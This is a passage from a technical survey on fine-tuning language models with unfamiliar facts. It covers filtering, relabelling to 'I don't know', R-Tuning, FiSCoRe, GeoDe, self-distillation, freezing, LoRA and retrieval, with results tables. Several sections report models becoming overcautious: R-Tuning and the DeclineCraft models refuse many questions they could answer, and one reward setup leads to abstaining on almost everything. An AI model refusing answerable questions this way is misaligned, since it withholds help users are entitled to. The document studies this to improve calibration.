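| 50% | 13 | 4,268 | 39.5% | 78.7% |
| 0% | 4 | 3,680 | 39.1% | 79.0% |

Almost all the improvement came from raising the share of known claims from 50% to 100%. Going from 0% to 50% hardly changed the share of claims supported on either test.

All three models were trained on the same refusals, but only the one trained entirely on known claims refused often. This is probably because unfamiliar material appeared in its training data only in prompts that were refused. When half the claims in ordinary answers are unfamiliar, the model is trained both to refuse such material and to write about it confidently. The placement of "I don't know" targets mattered in a similar way in Kang and colleagues' experiment.

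This is the closest equivalent of the PaLM 2 experiment for long answers, and it supports the view that unknown claims in the training data encourage unfounded answers. Its main weakness is the gap between 50% and 100% known claims. Qwen already knew 79% of the factual claims in the original OpenAssistant answers, so a developer would want to know the effect of filtering to raise this to 90% or 95%. The number of claims per answer also varied, from 16.5 in the fully known set to 12.6 in the fully unknown one, and the team tested only one model.

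The method is affordable for a small dataset. GPT-5-mini cost $44 for about 3,500 examples, which would come to about $12,700 for a million. Base models differ in which facts they can recall, so a developer would have to repeat the recall test and the rewriting for each new model.

### Replacing unknown answers with "I don't know"

Relabelling keeps the questions a model can't answer but changes their target answers. Gekhman and colleagues tried this with the PaLM 2 training set that was half known and half Unknown, giving every Unknown question the target "I don't know". The last two columns are calculated from the published figures and cover all test questions, including those the model declined to answer.

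| Target for Unknown questions | Stopping point | Questions answered | Accuracy on answered questions | Right, of all questions | Wrong, of all questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True answer | Early stopping | 100% | 43.0% | 43.0% | 57.0% |
| True answer | Convergence | 100% | 38.8% | 38.8% | 61.2% |
| "I don't know" | Early stopping | 58.7% | 61.8% | 36.3% | 22.4% |
| "I don't know" | Convergence | 55.6% | 61.8% | 34.4% | 21.2% |

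With the new labels, accuracy on answered questions held at 61.8%, but the model answered fewer questions as training went on. The share of all questions it answered correctly fell by about 2 percentage points, compared with 4 under the original labels.

Relabelling also reduced the number of right answers at both points. At early stopping, it led to about 7 fewer right answers and about 35 fewer wrong ones per 100 questions. This is a net benefit if a wrong answer does more than about a fifth as much harm as a right answer does good.

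In R-Tuning, which Zhang and colleagues introduced in 2024, the developer first asks the model every training question. The developer keeps the original target where the model answers correctly and replaces it with a statement that the model doesn't know where it answers incorrectly. The developer then fine-tunes the model on both groups.

R-Tuning labels each question from a single attempt, so chance would determine the label for a question like the one about Toledo District. The method can also label a lucky guess as knowledge and a badly formatted correct answer as ignorance.

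R-Tuning can also make a model abstain far too often on questions unlike those in its training set. An and Xu (2025), in *Teaching LLMs to Abstain via Fine-Grained Semantic Confidence Reward*, trained Llama 3 8B Instruct on Pararel, a set of fill-in-the-blank facts, and tested it on other kinds of questions. Their reliability score combines two F1 scores, one for correctly answering questions that the original model got right and one for abstaining on those it got wrong. The table compares R-Tuning with their method, FiSCoRe. Accuracy is the share of all questions that the model answered correctly.

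| Test | Original accuracy | R-Tuning: reliability; accuracy | FiSCoRe: reliability; accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pararel | 48.8 | 79.0; 40.5 | 74.3; 59.4 |
| TriviaQA | 68.4 | 49.5; 26.3 | 70.8; 61.7 |
| Natural Questions | 37.1 | 43.5; 10.8 | 61.3; 21.7 |
| SciQ | 65.3 | 39.5; 14.6 | 62.3; 52.4 |

R-Tuning was the more reliable method on Pararel itself. But on SciQ, a set of science exam questions, it cut accuracy from 65.3% to 14.6%, mostly because the model refused to answer questions it could have got right.

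### Training abstention with rewards or internal signals

FiSCoRe uses reinforcement learning instead of fixed labels. The model gives ten answers to each question and marks each one "sure" or "unsure", and "unsure" counts as abstaining. A separate model groups the answers by meaning. An answer earns the confidence reward if it is marked "sure" and belongs to a group of at least five, or if it is marked "unsure" and belongs to a smaller group.

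Suppose six of the ten answers are "Belmopan" and four are "Punta Gorda". The model earns the confidence reward for expressing confidence in Belmopan, which is wrong, and for expressing uncertainty about Punta Gorda, which is right. The reward depends only on agreement among the answers, so it can't correct an error that the model makes consistently. An and Xu therefore add a separate reward for correct answers. Without it, the model abstained on almost everything, because it could earn the full confidence reward by giving varied wrong answers and marking them all "unsure".

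An, Lou and colleagues (2026), in *Purging the Gray Zone*, keep supervised fine-tuning but choose the examples using the model's activations. They first train a linear probe on 10,000 TriviaQA questions to predict whether the model will answer correctly. For a question with activation vector x, the signed distance from the probe's boundary is

d(x) = (w · x + b) / ‖w‖

where w and b are the probe's learned weights and bias. A large positive value means that the model will probably answer correctly, and a large negative value means that it probably won't. Their method, GeoDe, keeps only the quarter of the remaining training questions that lie farthest from the boundary. Those on the positive side keep their true answers, and those on the negative side get "I don't know".

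Llama 3 8B Instruct scored 77.1 for reliability on TriviaQA after GeoDe and 74.4 after R-Tuning. On SciQ, it scored 68.3 and 63.5. Some of this improvement comes from dropping the ambiguous questions, since training with the probe's labels but without this selection gave 75.7 on TriviaQA and 64.5 on SciQ. The ambiguous questions probably include many MaybeKnown facts, the category that most improved PaLM 2's accuracy, so examples that teach a model to choose between competing answers may be poor examples for teaching it when to abstain.

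The two studies also suggest that the choice of training questions matters more than the choice of method. R-Tuning's reliability score on SciQ was 39.5 after training on Pararel but 63.5 after training on TriviaQA. The studies judged answers differently, so the scores aren't strictly comparable, but this gap is much larger than the one between R-Tuning and GeoDe. A developer who wants a model to abstain sensibly on many kinds of questions should probably include many kinds in the training data.

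### More abstention for fewer answers

*DeclineCraft* tests whether training a model to abstain makes it more selective or only more cautious. It has 700 answerable and 300 unanswerable questions about the video game Minecraft. The unanswerable ones are about features, such as copper horse armour, that were added after the date of the documents the models could search. It compares three models fine-tuned to abstain against the Qwen2.5 models they came from.

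Trust-Align 7B correctly abstained on 89.7% of the unanswerable questions, up from 57.0% before fine-tuning, but it attempted only 42.7% of the answerable ones. Trust-Align 3B changed similarly. Both models were about as accurate on the questions they attempted as they were before fine-tuning.

The questions the models declined were not much harder than the full set. Trust-Align 3B declined 395 answerable questions, and the original model scored 43.2% on those, compared with 49.1% on all 700. Well-targeted refusals would have fallen mainly on questions the original model got wrong. Some of these refusals, though, reflect the mismatch between the test's rules and the models' training.

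Abstain-R1 3B, which was trained with reinforcement learning, did better. It correctly abstained on 87.7% of the unanswerable questions and attempted 73.1% of the answerable ones. But much of the improvement in abstention came from its prompt. The original model correctly abstained on 35.7% of the unanswerable questions with the benchmark's standard prompt and 75.7% with Abstain-R1's prompt. When both models used Abstain-R1's prompt, training raised correct abstention by 12 points and lowered attempts at answerable questions by about 3 points.

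None of the three clearly beat the general models with the best combinations of abstention and attempts. Gemini 2.5 Flash, for example, also correctly abstained on 87.7% of unanswerable questions and attempted 78.7% of the answerable ones. *DeclineCraft* concludes that training for abstention moves models along the trade-off between abstaining and attempting instead of improving it. The trade-off is drawn from many different models, so it doesn't show the best any one of them could achieve.

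### Lowering confidence on risky words

A developer can also leave the training answers unchanged and alter how strongly the model learns particular words. *PRISM* (Xu, Zheng and Song, 2026) does this for words that carry factual claims, such as names and numbers. It divides each answer into sentences and gives each sentence a risk score from 0 to 1, with higher scores for less-supported claims. If a sentence relies on an earlier, riskier one, it takes that sentence's score.

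PRISM then adds a penalty to the ordinary training loss:

L = L_SFT + λ × average of [α × (−log(1 − p))]

Here p is the probability the model gives to the target token, and λ sets the overall strength of the penalty. The value of α is the sentence's risk score for tokens in factual claims and zero for all other tokens. The penalty grows as p approaches 1, so it counteracts the ordinary loss where the model is becoming very confident in a risky claim.

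PRISM also sets α to zero if the target token is not the model's first choice, or if reducing its probability in line with the risk score would make another token the first choice. Suppose the target has a probability of 0.80, the next most likely token has 0.10 and the risk score is 0.5. Halving the target's probability gives 0.40, and the other tokens' probabilities triple so that the total remains 1. The second token rises to 0.30, which is still below the target, so the penalty applies. If the second token had started at 0.15, it would have risen to 0.45, and PRISM would not apply the penalty.

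Xu and colleagues report that several models had higher average scores on factual tests and largely kept their general ability. The penalty worked best when it was weak, because a stronger one improved factual accuracy but reduced general ability.

These results have limited bearing on unknown facts. The risk score measures how well supported a claim is, not whether the base model knows it, so PRISM might not penalize a true but unfamiliar claim, such as dark matter's 85% share. The tests on PopQA and TriviaQA also gave the model five retrieved passages with each question, so they don't measure how well it answers from memory.

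## Early stopping, freezing parameters and self-distillation

A developer can change how the model learns instead of changing the training data. The right method depends on whether the model has to learn the new facts. A company that wants a chatbot to answer customers in a certain style may not care whether it remembers the product names in the training examples, but the chatbot has to learn those names if the company wants it to know the catalogue.

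### When the model doesn't need the new facts

Early stopping is the simplest protection, and it avoided most of the damage in PaLM 2. But it ended training before the model had learned most of the Unknown facts, so it doesn't help a developer who needs the model to learn those facts.

Early stopping also uses a single stopping point for all the data, which may not suit every dataset in a mixture. In *mSFT*, Koh, Jeon and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Qwen3 8B on a mixture of ten datasets. Accuracy peaked after 1.25 epochs on algebra problems and after 2.75 on science exam questions, so any single stopping point undertrains the model on science or overtrains it on algebra.

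Koh and colleagues' method trains on the whole mixture until accuracy on one dataset peaks. It then returns to the checkpoint saved at that peak and continues training without that dataset. It must find the remaining peaks again each time, because dropping one dataset moved them by 0.91 epochs on average. Across six models, average accuracy rose from 61.9% to 63.7%. They measured accuracy only on the ten tasks, so it isn't clear whether the method also protects facts outside the training data.

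A developer who uses answer quality to decide when to stop can also stop too late. When Kaplan and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen 2.5 1.5B on Alpaca, they chose epoch 4 as the stopping point because answer quality was highest there. By then, most of the drop in accuracy on held-out known facts had already happened.

Another option is freezing, where the developer trains some of the model's parameters and keeps the rest fixed. In their main experiment, Kaplan and colleagues trained different parts of Qwen 2.5 1.5B on the same mixture of known and Unknown facts. The table shows accuracy as a percentage.

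| Parameters that training could change | Known training facts | Unknown training facts | Held-out known facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention layers | 94.6 | 1.0 | 93.1 |
| Feed-forward layers, output matrix only | 95.6 | 8.6 | 91.8 |
| Feed-forward layers, input matrices only | 97.7 | 24.2 | 88.3 |
| Feed-forward layers | 99.7 | 94.1 | 78.2 |
| All | 99.0 | 94.6 | 78.0 |
| All, with no Unknown facts in the data | 99.9 | – | 95.8 |

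The more Unknown facts the model learned, the more held-out facts it lost. Kaplan and colleagues conclude that freezing works by keeping the model from learning new facts, and that any restriction with this effect should also work. But when they restricted training further, to only one of the four attention matrices, held-out accuracy was slightly lower, at 90.1–92.7%, probably because some of these models had not fully learned the question format.

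It's unclear whether training only the attention layers would protect a larger model. The paper's appendix on Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B states that training a single matrix prevented forgetting but training the whole attention block did not. However, the detailed results it cites show the whole block doing at least as well as any single matrix. A developer who freezes parameters in a larger model should therefore check how many of the new facts the model learned despite the freezing.

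Filtering out the Unknown facts protected held-out facts a little better than freezing did, but freezing doesn't require the developer to find out which facts are Unknown.

### Learning new facts with self-distillation

In distillation, a student model learns to match the output probabilities of a teacher model. In self-distillation, the teacher can be the same model, an earlier version of it, or the same model with a different input, according to *Self-Distillation for Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026). For example, *Learning without Overwriting* (2026) uses hints to correct the teacher's reasoning at the steps where it goes wrong. This let a model keep its performance on algebra as it learned probability, while ordinary supervised fine-tuning made it forget algebra.

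Kaplan and colleagues use an earlier version of the model as the teacher:

1. They train the model on known facts for one epoch, so that it learns the question format.
2. They save a frozen copy of it as the teacher.
3. They continue training on known and Unknown facts together, with a penalty for moving away from the teacher's probabilities.

The loss in the third step is

L = L_task + λ × L_distill

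L_distill = average over answer tokens of τ² × KL(p ‖ q)

where L_task is the ordinary training loss, p is the teacher's set of probabilities for the next token and q is the student's. KL(p ‖ q) = Σ p log(p/q) measures how far q is from p, and is zero when they are equal. λ sets the strength of the penalty, and τ is the temperature at which both models' probabilities enter it. The default settings are λ = 1 and τ = 0.5.

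The penalty applies to the same questions that teach the new facts, so it might seem to prevent the model from learning them. But the two parts of the loss can reach a compromise. With τ = 1, the loss for a single token is lowest when

q(y) = (t(y) + λ p(y)) / (1 + λ)

where t(y) is 1 for the target answer and 0 for every other answer. Suppose the teacher gives Italy 60%, Spain 38% and Greece 2% as the country of the invented town Bergadena, and the target is Greece. With λ = 1, the student's best probabilities are 51% for Greece, 30% for Italy and 19% for Spain. It now answers "Greece", but it still ranks Italy above Spain. Ordinary fine-tuning would keep pushing Greece towards 100%, and on the interference view, the larger changes this requires would also affect real towns such as Bergamo. (With τ = 0.5 and only two possible answers, the new answer would settle at about 63% if the teacher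 had given it almost no probability.)

Self-distillation reduced the drop in accuracy on held-out known facts from about 15 points to 2. The model still learned 93.4% of the Unknown facts, compared with 94.6% under ordinary SFT. In the two larger models, held-out accuracy ended at about 95% with self-distillation and 85–86% with ordinary SFT. The benefit was greater for facts the model recalled less reliably. In the 1.5B model, accuracy on MaybeKnown facts ended at about 58%, compared with 43% under ordinary SFT.

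A teacher copy saved before any fine-tuning made the model learn new facts more slowly and gave the lowest held-out accuracy, perhaps because this teacher had not yet learned the question format. Among copies saved after the first epoch, later ones protected less against forgetting. A stronger penalty (λ = 1.5) reduced forgetting, but the model needed many more epochs to learn the new facts.

Self-distillation seems to protect held-out facts by preserving the teacher's most likely alternatives. In a test with 10,000 invented places, the team applied the penalty only to the teacher's 76 most probable tokens at each position, about 0.05% of the vocabulary. This kept the drop on held-out facts to about 3 points. When they chose 76 tokens at random instead, the drop was about 10 points, the same as without self-distillation.

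These results come from models with at most 8 billion parameters, and the team didn't measure abstention. In the controlled experiments, every target was a definite answer, so the teacher had also learned to answer every question. Keeping the student close to that teacher doesn't train it to say "I don't know". A student might learn to abstain from a teacher that already did, but the experiments didn't include one. The penalty should also limit the model's confidence in its new answers, as the Bergadena example shows. Whether that improves calibration depends on how often those answers are right.

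### Why penalties on the weights did worse

A developer could instead try to prevent forgetting by limiting how much the parameters change. Kaplan and colleagues compared several such methods on the same data. For most of these methods, they used the best setting they found.

| Method | Held-out known facts (%) | Unknown facts learned (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary SFT | 78.0 | 94.6 |
| Weight decay | 80.4 | 90.9 |
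| Penalty on distance from earlier weights | 80.9 | 94.9 |
| Elastic weight consolidation | 82.6 | 94.8 |
| LoRA, rank 64 | 83.4 | 94.8 |
| Self-distillation | 90.8 | 93.4 |

Weight decay shrinks all the weights towards zero during training. The distance penalty adds λ‖θ − θ₀‖² to the loss, where θ is the model's current weights and θ₀ is the weights of an earlier copy. Elastic weight consolidation (EWC) also penalises changes from earlier weights, but more heavily for weights that seem important to what the model has already learned.

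A weight penalty treats equally large changes the same, even if one makes the model answer "Greece" for Milan and another leaves its answers unchanged. On the interference view, the harm comes from overlap between facts, and limiting the size of every update doesn't remove that overlap. Self-distillation constrains the answer probabilities instead, so it can allow large weight changes that have little effect on the outputs.

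EWC should in principle do better than a plain penalty, because it estimates which weights matter. It normally makes this estimate from the earlier task's data, which here would be all of the model's pretraining data. The team used a sample of known facts instead, so the comparison may understate what EWC could do with better data. A stronger penalty raised held-out accuracy to 86.9%, but the model then learned only 44.4% of the new facts.

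### Ordinary instruction data

The team also tried freezing and self-distillation on the 15,000 Alpaca examples, without retuning the settings. To measure answer quality, they had Llama 3.3 70B compare the model's answers with reference answers for 200 instructions. The first column of results shows how often Llama chose the model's answer, with ties counting as half.

| Training | Answer preferred at epoch 4 (%) | Held-out known facts at the end (%) |
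|---|---|---|
| None | 38.8 | 82.0 |
| Ordinary SFT | 50.5 | 79.5 |
| Self-distillation | 52.3 | 85.2 |
| Attention layers only | 47.2 | 86.0 |

Both methods protected the known facts. Freezing appeared to lower answer quality slightly, by 3.3 points compared with ordinary SFT. With only 200 instructions, each preference score has a standard error of about 3.5 points, so the true drop could be zero or considerably larger. The model with frozen feed-forward layers scored higher at epoch 2, at 50.3%, so stopping it earlier might avoid the drop. Even without stopping earlier, the drop is a small drawback for a developer who doesn't need the new facts.

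### Choosing where the penalty applies

A penalty like self-distillation protects a model's behaviour mainly on text similar to the text the developer applies it to. Shi, Kou and Zhou (2026), in *InstructReplay*, fine-tuned three chat models with 3 to 4 billion parameters on short questions and answers from recent biomedical articles or technical documents. Ordinary SFT shortened the models' median response on an instruction-following test from 190 words to 20. When asked for a letter, all in lower case, urging a friend to vote, SmolLM3-3B wrote one sentence that began with a capital letter.

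The team tried a penalty much like Kaplan's, with the original chat model as the teacher. One version applied the penalty to the new factual answers. The other applied it to answers that each model had first written itself, in response to 9,600 general instructions. The table averages the results over three models and two subjects and gives changes in percentage points. The general tests covered instruction-following, reasoning, maths, code and MMLU.

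| Method | Gain on questions about new facts | Average loss on general tests |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary SFT | 15.2 | 28.1 |
| LoRA | 5.1 | 13.7 |
| Penalty on the new answers | 14.0 | 20.6 |
| Penalty on answers to general instructions | 15.5 | 2.4 |

Applying the penalty to the new answers helped little in *InstructReplay*, although a similar method had worked well for Kaplan and colleagues. Their method probably worked better because their held-out questions had the same form as their training questions, so the penalty covered the behaviour they were testing. The new answers in *InstructReplay* were short answers about biomedical articles, which show little about how to write a letter. Its penalty was also weaker, with λ = 0.25.

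The source of the replayed answers also mattered. When Shi, Kou and Zhou trained directly on answers to the general instructions, without the teacher's probabilities, the average loss was 3.1 points with the model's own answers and 7.5 with the answers that came with the dataset. Neither version of the test covered abstention or safety behaviour. Developers who want to preserve a model's habit of saying "I don't know" could try including unanswerable questions among the general instructions, but the study doesn't show whether this works.

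Ordinary SFT lowered MMLU scores by an average of only 0.4 points, compared with 35 points on the four tests that required a written answer. MMLU was the only test that the team scored from the probabilities of the answer options. Much of the damage was therefore to how the models answered, and a developer who checked only multiple-choice scores would have missed it.

### LoRA as a safeguard

LoRA might seem safe because it leaves the original weights fixed. It adds a product of two small matrices to each weight matrix W₀ that it adapts:

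W = W₀ + BA

The model then computes its answers with W, so they can change even when the original weights stay fixed. In the associative-memory account, storing one new fact requires only a rank-one update, which even the smallest LoRA adapter can make.

In *InstructReplay*, LoRA halved the drop in general test scores compared with ordinary SFT, but the models gained only a third as much on the new facts. For each point gained on those facts, they lost 2.7 points on general tests with LoRA and 1.8 with SFT.

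Pletenev and colleagues found that LoRA can also stop a chat model from declining to answer. Before training, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct declined 15% of their 21,036 questions, with replies such as "I cannot verify the...". It declined under 4% after training on one new fact and none after training on ten.

The model trained on ten facts also became repetitive, giving fewer than half as many different answers as before. "Alençon", a French town, appeared 9,393 times among about 210,000 answers. Training used rank 1, the lowest possible, but ran for ten epochs at a high learning rate, so fewer epochs or a lower rate might do less harm.

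Adding ten known facts for each new one gave mixed results. With 3,000 new facts, the share of facts that moved to a lower knowledge category fell from 23.5% to 14.9%, but the model learned only 48% of the new facts instead of 98%. With 500 new facts, the share that moved down rose slightly, from 19.5% to 21.3%. Known facts helped at the end of training in KnownPatch, but adding more of them throughout training doesn't reliably help.

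A newer alternative adds memory layers to the model and updates only a few of their slots. *Continual Learning via Sparse Memory Finetuning* (2025) reports that a model trained this way learned more of the target facts than models trained with LoRA or full fine-tuning, and forgot much less on NaturalQuestions and GSM8K. *Improving Sparse Memory Finetuning* (2026) adds such layers to already pretrained models and also finds little forgetting. Most existing models don't have these layers, so this method takes more work than the others.

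### Mixing in other text

Replay only partly prevented the collapse in Zucchet's small models, and it requires the old training data. Chen, Geng and colleagues (2024), in *Continual Memorization of Factoids in Language Models*, tested whether unrelated text could replace that data. They trained Llama 3 8B on 2,000 unfamiliar facts until it could reproduce them all, then on a second dataset.

When the first set of facts came from TriviaQA, the model recalled 39.8% of it on average after learning a second set. Adding two passages of general text for every example in the second set raised this to 90.6%. The passages shared almost no facts with the first set, so the model couldn't simply have relearned the answers from them. Adding random words at this stage made forgetting worse.

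The model had only just memorised these facts. For facts it had known since pretraining, the benefit depended on what the second dataset contained. The table shows the average share of known TriviaQA facts that the model still recalled.

| Text mixed into the second dataset | After training on new facts (%) | After training on maths, code or chat (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 25.9 | 36.6 |
| General knowledge text | 54.6 | 18.1 |
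| Scientific papers | 63.0 | 22.0 |
| General web text | 55.6 | 26.5 |
| Random words | 22.5 | 16.8 |

Mixing in real text roughly doubled recall when the new data were facts but lowered it when they were maths, code or chat. Developers therefore can't assume that adding general text to a fine-tuning set will always protect the model's knowledge.

The team also deliberately overtrained the models to cause as much forgetting as possible. Afterwards, the models scored only 17.5–27% on MMLU, where random guessing gets about 25%. The size of the benefit may be very different in an ordinary training run.

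Chen and colleagues also compared mixing with other safeguards, and the order was almost the reverse of Kaplan's. After training on other facts, the model recalled 37.8% of the TriviaQA facts with no protection, 38.9% with a penalty for moving away from the output probabilities of the "original reference model", 48.9% with EWC and 83.4% with LoRA. Mixing in text at both stages gave 88.4%. If the reference model was the one from before the first stage, it had never learned the facts that the penalty was meant to protect. The result would then be weak evidence against self-distillation, but it would show that a teacher model can preserve only facts it has learned.

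### Leaving the facts outside the model

A developer can also use retrieval-augmented generation instead of training on new facts. A program searches a collection of documents for passages related to the question and adds them to the prompt. The model's parameters don't change, so adding a document to the collection can't cause forgetting.

In *Fine-Tuning or Retrieval?*, Ovadia, Brief and colleagues (2023) compared retrieval with continued pretraining on Wikipedia articles. With GPT-4's help, they wrote 910 multiple-choice questions about US events that happened after the models' training data ended. The table shows accuracy as a percentage.

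| Model | Original | Continued pretraining | Continued pretraining with ten paraphrases | Retrieval | Paraphrases and retrieval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 48.1 | 50.4 | 58.8 | 87.5 | 83.0 |
| Llama 2 7B | 35.3 | 21.9 | 39.2 | 58.5 | 52.0 |
| Orca 2 7B | 45.6 | 51.1 | 56.6 | 87.6 | 82.6 |

Retrieval was much better for all three models. Continued pretraining on the articles alone raised accuracy by a few points for two of them and left Llama 2 below the 25% expected from guessing. Rewriting each passage in ten ways helped every model, and accuracy rose with the number of versions. *From Memorization to Absorption* (2026) likewise says that training on raw documents often produces shallow memorisation, which leaves the model unable to recall the facts or reason with them.

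All three models also did worse with retrieval after continued pretraining than with retrieval alone. Training on the facts had evidently made the models worse at using documents that stated those facts.

The test favoured retrieval because each question came from a passage in the collection that the program searched. On five MMLU subjects, where the questions matched the collection less closely, the gains were much smaller. On anatomy, for example, retrieval raised Mistral's accuracy from 55.6% to 68.1%. Ovadia and colleagues also found no reliable rule for how many passages to add.

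Retrieval can cause errors too. *Transformer-Based Language Models Across Domain Verticals* (2026) calls it the default for companies whose models must answer questions about company documents, but notes that if the search finds the wrong passage, the model will faithfully quote it. Some systems search only when the model requests it. *From Memorization to Absorption* points out that this often fails when the model has just enough information to give a confident wrong answer. For example, a model that wrongly gives Belmopan as the capital of Toledo District with high confidence may never request a search. A developer can make the system search before every factual answer, but Pletenev and colleagues note that searching makes responses slower.
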